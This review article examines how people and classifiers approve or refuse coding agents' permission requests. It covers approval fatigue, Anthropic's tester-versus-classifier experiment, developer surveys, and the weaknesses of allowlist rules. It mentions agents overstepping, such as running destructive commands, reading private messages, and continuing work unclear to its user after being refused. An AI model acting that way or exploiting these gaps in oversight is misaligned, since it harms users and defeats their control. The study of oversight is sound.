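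A user who approves 97% of commands could be catching every dangerous one or none, since people also refuse harmless commands for many reasons, such as changing their mind about the task or preferring to do that step themselves.

OpenAI's Auto-review approves an even larger share of requests than people do. In a sample of OpenAI's own Codex work from March 2026, it approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox. The sample seems to have included only requests that people had also approved, which would raise the rate. Still, boredom can't explain the high rate, because models don't get bored by repeated requests.

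The rise from 93% to 97% is weak evidence that users' attention fell. Anthropic does not explain the rise. The models changed in those five months, and some users moved to auto mode, so those still answering prompts in August may have been a different group doing different work. If anything, saved "don't ask again" rules should have lowered the rate by removing easy approvals.

Anthropic's other comparison is somewhat more informative. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they are clearly willing to refuse things. But there would be some gap even if everyone read every prompt. A plan can be wrong in many more ways than a single command, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes. Someone who has just accepted a good plan should also approve most of the commands that carry it out.

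To test whether people notice dangerous commands, researchers have to choose commands they know are dangerous, show them to participants, and count the refusals.

### One altered prompt per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research firm recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

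The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, which replaces the user's review, blocked it in 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked the command in 800 sessions where the tester had approved it, and allowed it in 6 where the tester had refused. By subtraction, the tester and the classifier both stopped the command in 137 sessions and both allowed it in 110.

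| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many sessions, chance is a minor worry. The 95% interval around the human figure runs from about 12% to 16%.

Willison accepted the main result but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. The table suggests that having a person check the commands the classifier allows would add very little. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, or 5%, and 15% of those it blocked. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

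If human and classifier mistakes were unrelated, testers would have refused about 16 of those 116 commands. They refused far fewer, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too.

Anthropic did not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands during the experiment, and a reviewer that refused everything would score 100%. However, indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the classifier's lead. Anthropic says the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test on employees' real work.

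### How much of the failure was fatigue

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue.

But most of the mistakes can't have come from fatigue that built up during the session. If testers had refused 17% of the commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143. The decline therefore accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 approvals, or 4%. Some testers may have arrived with habits from other products, which would make fatigue's total share larger. Others may not have understood the command, or may have trusted the study not to hurt anything.

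The decline is also less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different stages rather than following each person over time. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester saw the command. People who click through prompts quickly may reach 50 sooner, so the late group may have included more testers who were careless from the start.

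Anthropic also doesn't give the size of the late group. If it contained 100 people, the 95% interval around the 5% figure would be about 2% to 11%, still clearly below 17%.

Rarity could produce the same decline. Psychologists have long known that people miss more targets when targets seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, treat this as a shift in criterion, meaning that people come to need stronger evidence before they report a target. They put the share of real targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%, and dangerous agent commands may be about as rare.

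A tester who has seen 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect another, whether or not they are tired. This expectation is hard to separate from habituation because the same run of harmless prompts causes both. The difference matters for the remedy because a rest might restore a tester's attention but wouldn't change what they have correctly learned about how often a command is dangerous.

### Possible biases

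The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so the experiment probably makes people look worse than they are on their own machines. A sensible person might approve a deletion in a disposable environment but refuse it on a laptop holding their family photographs. Motivation does seem to matter, since *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found, as its title indicates, that motivated people are less prone to missing rare targets.

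Knowing they were being evaluated could have made testers more or less careful than usual. Some would have read more closely, which would make people look more careful than they are in ordinary work. Others may have concentrated on finishing the coding task, or assumed that the organisers would not let anything go wrong.

The testers' knowledge of code is also unclear. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption on its chart, which Willison reproduced. If many of them didn't write code for a living, some would have failed to recognise a dangerous command that most Claude Code users would spot.

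The altered prompt may have made the dangerous command easier to spot, because a command inserted from outside the session has no particular connection to the work. In the incidents described earlier, the harmful command usually looked like the next step in the task, such as clearing a cache or running the tests, so people may do even worse with real accidents. The classifier probably benefited as well, since it missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach in Anthropic's earlier test, compared with 11% here.

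Anthropic also built the classifier, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Even a scrupulous company would tend to regard the kinds of command its classifier was built to block as "clearly dangerous", which would favour the classifier. The article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't repeat the test or judge how obvious the danger was.

If users caught three times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%. To match the classifier, they would have to catch about six and a half times as many. The classifier therefore probably beats typical users on commands of this kind, but the testers' 13.6% catch rate is a poor estimate of what a developer would catch when their own files were at stake.

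A typical user is also a low standard for comparison. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

### Two comparisons from outside Anthropic

Researchers who don't sell an agent product found that people stopped a much larger share of unsafe actions, though under quite different conditions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set.

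Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. They refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45%), even though the prompt left out the original restriction and the agent's earlier steps. They took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision, which is too long for reflexive clicking.

They also refused 8% of the harmless requests. Someone with the same habits who faced 1 unsafe request in 100 would approve about 91% of all requests. That is lower than the approval rate among Claude Code's users and would look like closer scrutiny, but this person would still approve more than half of the unsafe requests.

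In Yan's experiment, 34 people had to approve or refuse each of the 18 actions in the scripted day. On average, they stopped 59.6% of the seven overreaching actions. Their answers varied greatly by action. 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many people would welcome the phone call, so approving something they had not asked for wasn't always a mistake.

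| Study | People answering | Unsafe or unrequested actions shown to each | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

People refused far more often when unsafe requests were common, as expected from research on rare targets. But the studies differ in so many other ways that rarity may not be the main reason. Participants in the two smaller studies only had to judge the agent's requests, while Anthropic's testers also had a coding task to complete.

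### Why asking more often can protect less

If each prompt uses up some attention, a routine prompt leaves less for a dangerous one later. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this trade-off. In the model, an automated guard gives every proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a person for approval.

A dangerous action can therefore get through because the guard let it run or because the person approved it. When the threshold is lower, the guard lets fewer dangerous actions run, but the person has to answer more prompts and becomes less reliable. Turan gives the chance that the person catches a dangerous action as:

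*r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))*

Here *n* is the number of prompts the person has already answered, and *C* is their capacity, the number they can handle before their attention starts to slip. A person with a capacity of 25 catches everything for the first 25 prompts, 60% after 45 prompts and 20% from 65 on.

Turan ran 125 labelled actions through this model at different thresholds. At each capacity, sending every action to the person let more danger through than sending about two-thirds of them.

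| Capacity | Safest share of actions to send to the person | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is because, in the formula, each prompt past the person's capacity lowers their chance of catching a later dangerous command by 2 percentage points. Suppose one dangerous command is still to come, and the agent first asks about a routine action that has a 1-in-100 chance of being dangerous. Asking prevents at most 0.01 harmful actions on average but adds 0.02 to the chance of missing the later command, so it does more harm than good. This no longer holds once the person's chance of catching a dangerous command has fallen to 20%, because 20% is the formula's minimum.

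The argument is sound if people tire in roughly this way, but Turan assumed the decline without testing it and acknowledges that the results follow directly from that assumption. The safest shares, 64% to 72%, also don't carry over to a real product, because 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. In ordinary work the safest share would presumably be much lower.

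The labels were also open to dispute, because Turan assigned them alone and three AI personas standing in for human reviewers agreed only moderately on which actions were risky.

The idea of a tiring reviewer came from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues trained a system to divide image-classification tasks between a model and a simulated person, whose performance improves during a warm-up period and then declines. The system classified more images correctly than methods that assumed constant human performance. Zhang and colleagues took the shape of this performance curve from psychology research, so their work doesn't show how people tire when they supervise agents either.

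Anthropic's experiment provides rough measurements for fresh and tired users, and they are much lower than Turan assumed. Turan's fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% even early in a session. The measured rates can still illustrate the trade-off:

*share of dangerous commands stopped = share shown to the user × share of those that the user refuses*

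If a system shows every dangerous command to a tired user, the user stops 5% of them. Another system drops most of the routine prompts, which keeps the user fresh, but it also fails to show 40% of the dangerous commands. The fresh user stops 17% of the remaining 60%, or about 10% of the total. The second system therefore stops about twice as many dangerous commands, even though 40% of them run with no check. It would stop more than the first system as long as it showed the user more than about 29% of the dangerous commands (5 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.29).

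This works only if the system can tell routine commands from dangerous ones fairly well. Randomly dropping 40% of prompts would cut 50 prompts to 30, which might not prevent approval fatigue.

Stopping 10% is also a poor result. At these rates, even a fresh user who saw every dangerous command would approve five out of six. People might refuse more if most prompts were worth refusing, as in the two smaller experiments, but nobody has shown this for developers at work.

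Few studies have directly tested asking people for approval less often, and their results are mixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which having people review only selected cases, rather than all of them, raised the detection rate by about 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

In Yan's experiment, a group of 44 people supervised the same scripted day, but a model approved eight of the harmless actions for them. They answered 10 prompts instead of 18, including all seven overreaching actions. They refused 53.9% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that answered every prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. They should have refused more if having fewer prompts had preserved their attention. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a developer who answers a hundred in an afternoon.

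## How developers handle repeated requests

Anthropic's testers worked in a prepared environment, with nothing of their own at risk. Researchers have mostly studied how developers treat permission prompts in their own projects by asking them, as two surveys did in the second half of 2026. A study from June used behavioural records instead, but these covered the related task of reviewing code that agents had written.

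### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, half of whom use them daily. They recruited 124 through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They discarded most of the 583 submissions, including 251 because the respondent rushed through a survey meant to take at least 20 minutes.

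Respondents to the survey reported how often they approved seven kinds of action "without close review". The share who said they did so often was highest for internet access, outside services and connected tools, at 36%, and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%. The other five kinds, including destructive commands, fell in between.

Overall, 64% of the developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review. This is much higher than the figure for any single kind because a developer needed only one to be counted. Someone who approves every web request without close review but checks every deletion carefully would count, and may be behaving sensibly. Wu and colleagues accept that a quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar or low-risk.

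In the survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.42, so careful reviewers might have less than half the odds of approving this way, or somewhat higher odds. The survey shows that many careful code reviewers still approve some actions without close review, but it can't show that the two habits are unrelated.

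One reviewing habit did go with closer attention to prompts. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review:

- reading sensitive files
- accessing personal or proprietary data
- changing production settings
- running destructive or privileged commands

Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. That works for a file edit, but a command such as `rm -rf` normally produces no diff before it runs. Reviewing diffs may also simply be a sign of a careful person. Only six of the 76 pairings of review habits with action types were statistically significant, including this one. One of the six ran in the opposite direction, with developers who consulted documentation more likely to let an agent read sensitive files without a close look.

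Wu and colleagues found no sign that people who give an agent more autonomy compensate by reviewing its remaining requests more closely. They compared the autonomy that people granted in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, with how they approved the seven kinds of action. In 48 of the 77 pairings, people who granted more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and in none did they approve significantly fewer that way. They also didn't use significantly more safeguards. People's answers about autonomy and approval may both reflect how much they trust the agent.

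Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Heavy use could explain some of the gap, since heavy users probably hear about more incidents and answer more prompts. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, the odds ratio fell only from 3.02 to 2.76. But they didn't measure how many prompts each person faced, and differences in that number could still explain much of the gap. Some people may also have learned about incidents through their own hasty approvals, and a survey taken at one point in time can't show which came first.

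The lack of a prompt count matters even more for approval fatigue. Wu and colleagues leave for future work the hypothesis that people review requests less closely as a session goes on. They also didn't ask about allowlists, so two people who gave the same answer may have seen very different prompts.

### Why people stop reading

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about change over time. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the answers to write a survey that 115 people completed. Eight of them had never noticed an agent asking for permission, which left 107 for the questions below. Respondents could choose several answers.

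| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They refuse blanket permission and prefer to answer each time | 22.4% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look harder at write, delete or privilege requests | 76.6% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

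In a separate question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least a fifth of respondents claimed close attention without claiming to read requests carefully. This group may mean that they pick out the requests that matter. About a third of respondents said they check which file a request names, and a quarter said they look mainly at the command or title.

The developers interviewed gave several reasons for moving to blanket approval, only some of which involved fatigue. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and the developer said, "after that, I stopped caring". This closely resembles habituation. The same developer also said there were too many requests to go through. Another still read each request before approving it, and called this exhausting.

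A third developer said that having to click something every 10 seconds "defeats the point of being faster", and sometimes went straight to bypass mode. That choice is about speed, so a less tiring prompt might not change it. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to meet a deadline.

Other interviewees supervised the agent less closely because its access was restricted. Three paid less attention when it was running in a sandbox. Some gave blanket approval but kept certain commands, credentials or sensitive code off-limits. Relying on these restrictions instead of close attention is reasonable if they work.

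Refusing a request can also leave a developer unsure what the agent will do. One developer turned down several requests while debugging with Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. People have less reason to study a request if they can't tell whether refusing it has any effect. Yet the same developer also described an agent asking to delete the C: drive, one of the few reported cases of a prompt exposing a disastrous command. The developer asks why a deletion is necessary and, if there is a good reason, does it by hand.

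In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) heard about similar compromises from 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. They conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. For example, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. That shortcut can save hours of reading, but it doesn't help when running the tests causes the damage, as in the rebuilt Replit incident.

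Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented. They suspect that the share who have become less careful is higher than 34%, because people tend to underreport becoming less careful. They also didn't record which products respondents used or how many prompts they saw.

### What 400 code reviewers did

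People's accounts of their attention are unreliable, so records of what they did are valuable. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that someone normally reviews before they are added. The study used public GitHub data from about seven months of 2025 and selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents. Together they had written 11,429 reviews, each of which approved the change, requested revisions or only commented.

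Reviewers approved more often as they gained experience. Approvals made up 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth of their experience and 42.4% in the last tenth. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to specific lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This figure is safer because the same 400 people contribute to both halves. Yu and colleagues don't make clear whether the same people contribute to every tenth, and the last tenth may come mostly from the busiest reviewers. Between the two halves, 52% of people became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest didn't change.

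Approval could have risen because the changes became easier to review. Yu and colleagues found that the monthly median number of lines changed stayed flat. This rules out a simple shift to smaller changes, but changes of the same size could still have become simpler or better written.

Approval could also have changed because of something that affected every reviewer during 2025, such as a shift in the projects' standards. To separate this from the effect of experience, Yu and colleagues fitted a model for each of 343 reviewers that predicted approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. More experience predicted more approval for 65% of reviewers, while the date had almost no effect on average. But the models can only weakly separate the two effects, because each person's experience rises with the date and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews.

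A comparison with code written by people is more convincing, because reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything. In January 2025, they approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's in the same projects. By June, they approved 29.1% of people's pull requests, about 10 points below the rate for agents.

The reviewers may, however, have been responding to better code. The companies behind the main agents all updated them in 2025, and better code from agents would raise approval only for the agents' changes. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality and acknowledge that they cannot rule this explanation out. They still favour habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Better code would produce that pattern too, since reviewers who find less to object to approve more changes and write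 fewer comments.

The median time before a review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues attribute this to longer queues, but the records don't show when a reviewer began reading. A lack of comments also doesn't prove that a change was ignored, because, as *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) points out, maintainers may inspect a change without leaving any trace.

Other GitHub data are more encouraging. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined 2,860 projects and found that people were increasingly reviewing agents' work. The share of agents' accepted pull requests that had no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for code written by people. Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict with the habituation result, but both could be right. More pull requests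 may get a review while each reviewer becomes quicker to approve, and most of their data come from later months than the habituation study's. They also warn that some of their findings reverse depending on whether the developer who launched the agent counts as a reviewer or the author.

Even if habituation explains the whole rise, reviewing code is only partly like answering a permission prompt. Reviewers of a pull request look at finished work, can set it aside and return to it, and can usually undo a merge with version control. A permission prompt interrupts developers in the middle of a task, and they have to predict what a command will do when the result may be irreversible.

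Problems are also much more common in pull requests than in permission prompts. Even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of pull requests outright, while Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. Research on rare targets suggests that attention would decline more with prompts, but the pull-request data can't confirm that. Wu and colleagues also found that how careful people were with code did little to predict how they would treat an action, which is another reason for caution in applying the pull-request findings to prompts.

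### What people report and what the logs record

The survey answers are compatible with Anthropic's usage data. Only 21% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they approve by default, but developers who read requests carefully can also have a 97% approval rate. The 22% who refuse blanket permission could be among the 38% of Claude Code users who have never used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

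The finding that 77% say they look more closely at write, delete and privilege requests is harder to interpret. If they do, much of the careless approval is harmless, because people save their attention for the prompts that can destroy data. Wu and colleagues' figures are roughly compatible with this, since between 21% and 36% of their respondents often approved destructive or privileged commands without close review. But Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. People may look more closely than usual but still only briefly, or they may take more care with their own files than the testers did.

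People can misjudge their own attention in either direction. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study of 32 code reviewers, who were shown some code labelled as written by a language model. Twenty said the label made no difference to how they reviewed. Yet reviewers looked longer at the labelled code, and even those who reported no change tended to be drawn to it. In a survey about security, people may well overstate their attention instead, because they know which answer sounds responsible.

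None of the three main studies measured damage. The two surveys did not count lost files, and Yu and colleagues did not check whether the approved code caused faults. It is therefore unknown whether the 64% who often approve something without close review lose more data than the other 36%, because the 64% could be skipping only the prompts that don't matter.

A developer who approves without reading may also hope to catch mistakes by watching the agent work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watch the output and step in when necessary. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns in almost 18,000 sessions whose logs developers had agreed to share, close to the 5% that Anthropic reported for new Claude Code users.

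Most of these interruptions seem to be about getting the work right. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers step in when an agent misunderstands the task, but only 34% do so because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. For its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the study lists five common reasons. Users were supplying missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other three reasons were that users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. Stopping a dangerous command is not on the list, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

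## Allowlists and standing rules

Developers can stop repeated prompts without turning off all prompts by saving an answer as a standing rule. The simplest way is to click "don't ask again" in a permission prompt. In an example from Claude Code Docs, the prompt for `npm test` includes an option to allow `npm test *` without asking again. The asterisk matches any text, so the rule covers the command with any options. If the agent joins several commands in one line, one click can save up to five rules, one for each command that needed approval.

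According to OpenAI's *Rules*, adding a command to Codex's allowlist saves a rule in the user's configuration, not the project's, and matching commands then run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Codex may also propose a rule when it asks to leave the sandbox. OpenAI tells users to review the proposal carefully, but it appears in a permission prompt, and a user in the habit of approving prompts may accept it like any other.

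Users can also write rules by hand, and those can be much broader. These examples use Claude Code's format, in which "Bash" means the shell and a final `:*` means the same as a space followed by an asterisk.

| Rule | What it lets run without a prompt |
|---|---|
| `Bash(npm test)` | That exact command |
| `Bash(npm test *)` | The test command with any options |
| `Bash(git *)` | Every git command, including those that discard uncommitted work |
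| `Bash(python:*)` | Any Python program |
| `Bash` | Every shell command |

A rule that allows the Python interpreter to run with any arguments allows anything a Python program can do, including deleting files and starting other commands. A user might write the rule just to avoid approving one harmless script after another.

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a shell rule by hand as of June 2026, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had interpreter rules that were nearly as broad. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. The first reading would mean that almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, and the second that just under half did, or about 24% of all users. Anthropic also says the practice was growing by roughly five percentage points every five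 weeks. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on.

Even the lower reading makes incident reports harder to interpret. Someone in Manual mode with a rule that allows Python can truthfully report that prompts were on, although the agent could have done almost anything without triggering a prompt.

Rules also tend to accumulate. In their review of 21 agent products, Wang and colleagues note that "always allow" clicks only widen what an agent may do. As of April 2026, they found only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, with any way to narrow those permissions again. Claude Code's current documentation describes a screen where users can see and remove their saved rules, but an unneeded rule is easy to forget because it causes no prompts that would give users a reason to check.

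### Rules match a command's text, not its effect

An allow rule compares the text of a command with a pattern, without predicting what the command will do. A rule for `terraform destroy` would match whether the state file listed a few duplicates, as Grigorev believed, or his whole production system. Even an exact rule for `make test` would have let through the command that wiped the live records in the rebuilt Replit incident.

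Rules that forbid commands can also fail, because a differently worded command can have the same effect. Anthropic writes that a rule against a program covers the form of the command Claude usually produces and isn't a security boundary around that program. It recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold however a command is worded. Cursor describes its approval settings, from the allowlist to the classifier, as "best-effort guardrails".

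Matching text has the advantage of being predictable, whereas a classifier may give different results for the same command at different times. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends the allowlist to people who want "deterministic behavior with a small set of trusted repeat actions".

Yan built a system in which the user instead sets one rule for each consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. A model reads the name and description of each tool an agent can use and labels which consequences the tool can have. In a test on 120 tools, many of them chosen to be difficult, a rule forbidding a consequence missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending the model's uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. When the model classified a set of ten ambiguous tools again, five received different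 action labels. Yan concludes that the system is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

### Yan's experiment with standing rules

Yan tested whether people write good rules even when the labels are correct. The test, on 4 and 5 August 2026, was the experiment with the scripted day of 18 actions, and Yan fixed the labels in advance so that the model's mistakes couldn't affect the result. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, an airport trip and travel planning. Its seven overreaching actions included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

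One group answered all 18 prompts. A second group decided only the ten actions that a model passed on to them, which included all the overreaching ones. Before the day began, each person in the third group set their own rules by choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

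| | Approval of every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment for differences between the actions, people with their own rules blocked overreach 20.1 percentage points less often than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked it 14.5 points less often than people with model review (3.2 to 25.8), but this gap was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through.

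The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not clearly save time. People with rules spent about 13 seconds less in total than people who answered every prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, since people write the rules only once.

The model review in this experiment was also much weaker than Claude Code's classifier review. It never blocked anything, so a person made the final decision on every overreaching action. The experiment therefore can't show whether standing rules protect people better or worse than a classifier that can block actions.

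### Why the rules protected so little

Participants mostly wrote rules that postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "automatically". The seven overreaching actions came up 245 times. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them, "automatically" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, which accounts for most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

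If the people who set rules had approved prompts only as often as the people who answered all 18, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, almost the same share as that group. So the "automatically" rules did little damage overall. The people who set rules blocked less because they approved more of the prompts that their own rules triggered.

Nobody knows why people with rules approved so much more. Fatigue is unlikely after so few prompts. The most cautious participants may have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts, but the blocking rate of 39.6% already includes what the cautious participants' rules stopped. The assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with rules, even though ten of them had forbidden it, and for 12 of the 34 who approved every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan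 didn't test this, and people with rules reported about as much control as the others.

Some participants also contradicted their earlier answers. Before the task, Yan asked them about examples of each kind of action. Participants later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreach to which they had answered "never". They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, which is a legitimate reason to want to be asked.

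Assignment wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. Among the 94 participants from the initial random phase, the gap between the rules group and the per-action approval group was larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. The participants also had no money or messages of their own at stake.

### Whether this extends to developers

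Developers who write rules for Claude Code seem to have the opposite problem. Yan's participants had to choose a rule for every category and usually chose "ask". Claude Code's Manual mode already asks before most shell commands, so developers who want to decide case by case don't need to write a rule. Those who do write one usually want fewer prompts, and Anthropic's figures suggest that many of them stop nearly all prompts. The main danger for them is a command that runs without anyone seeing it. Unseen actions accounted for only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions in Yan's experiment.

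Some of Yan's findings may still carry over. Salerno and colleagues found that developers' decisions depend on the scope and risk of an action, whether it fits the task, and where the agent is running. A rule written in advance can't account for most of this, so a developer may have good reason to prefer being asked. However, Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy people gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. This may be because many developers settle on a general level of trust instead of weighing each kind of work separately, and a blanket rule suits that habit. Neither study looked at the rules people had saved.

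The two groups of findings also conflict over how a product should help. Yan suggests that it could detect repeated approvals, such as messages to the same recipient, and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. If a developer has approved the same deletion ten times without reading the request, a rule based on those approvals would permanently allow a deletion the developer never reviewed. Yan's confirmation step helps only if the developer reads the proposed rule more carefully than the previous ten requests.

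### The case for narrow rules

A narrow rule removes the prompts a person is most likely to answer by habit and leaves the unusual ones in place. Suppose a session would produce 60 prompts, 40 of them for the same three build and test commands. Three exact rules would cut the session to 20 prompts, and every unfamiliar command would still need approval. A rule allowing any Python command might remove as many prompts, but it would also let a faulty cleanup script run without approval. The Gemini CLI user who clicked "allow always" during a package installation and then lost a home directory may have accepted a similarly broad rule without realising it.

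The "never" rules in Yan's experiment also show the value of precision. Ten of the 16 covered private information, where every action was overreach. These ten rules blocked 20 overreaching actions and no necessary ones. By subtraction, the other six, which covered spending, sending and deleting, blocked 11 overreaching actions and 11 necessary ones. In real work, where most actions are necessary, a broad ban would block more necessary actions for each overreaching one.

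Narrow rules take more effort, however. Commands vary slightly from one run to the next, so an exact rule often fails to match and the user is asked for approval again. After writing several such rules, a tired user may well settle for an asterisk. Anthropic advises putting the asterisk after the word that determines what a program does. For example, `git log *` allows viewing the history without allowing every other git command.

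Users can also combine a broad permission with narrower exceptions. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a developer can allow git in general and still require a prompt before a push. An allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. OpenAI's Codex also applies the strictest matching rule, and it lets users attach examples of commands that a rule should and shouldn't match. Codex checks those examples when it loads the rules, so it can catch a pattern broader than its writer intended.

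### Rules set by an administrator

People usually save a rule in the middle of a task, when they want an approval prompt to go away. An administrator can set the rules beforehand, knowing where the production credentials are and without a deadline to finish the task. This also avoids the problem in Yan's experiment, where people were reluctant to commit to a firm answer.

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all let administrators set rules centrally. In Claude Code, no user or project setting can override an administrator's permission rule. A sample settings file from Anthropic blocks access to a folder of secrets, turns off bypass mode and makes Claude Code ignore all rules written by users or projects. A sample from OpenAI restricts Codex to its sandbox and requires approval before shell programs start. Cursor gives team settings priority over individual and project settings.

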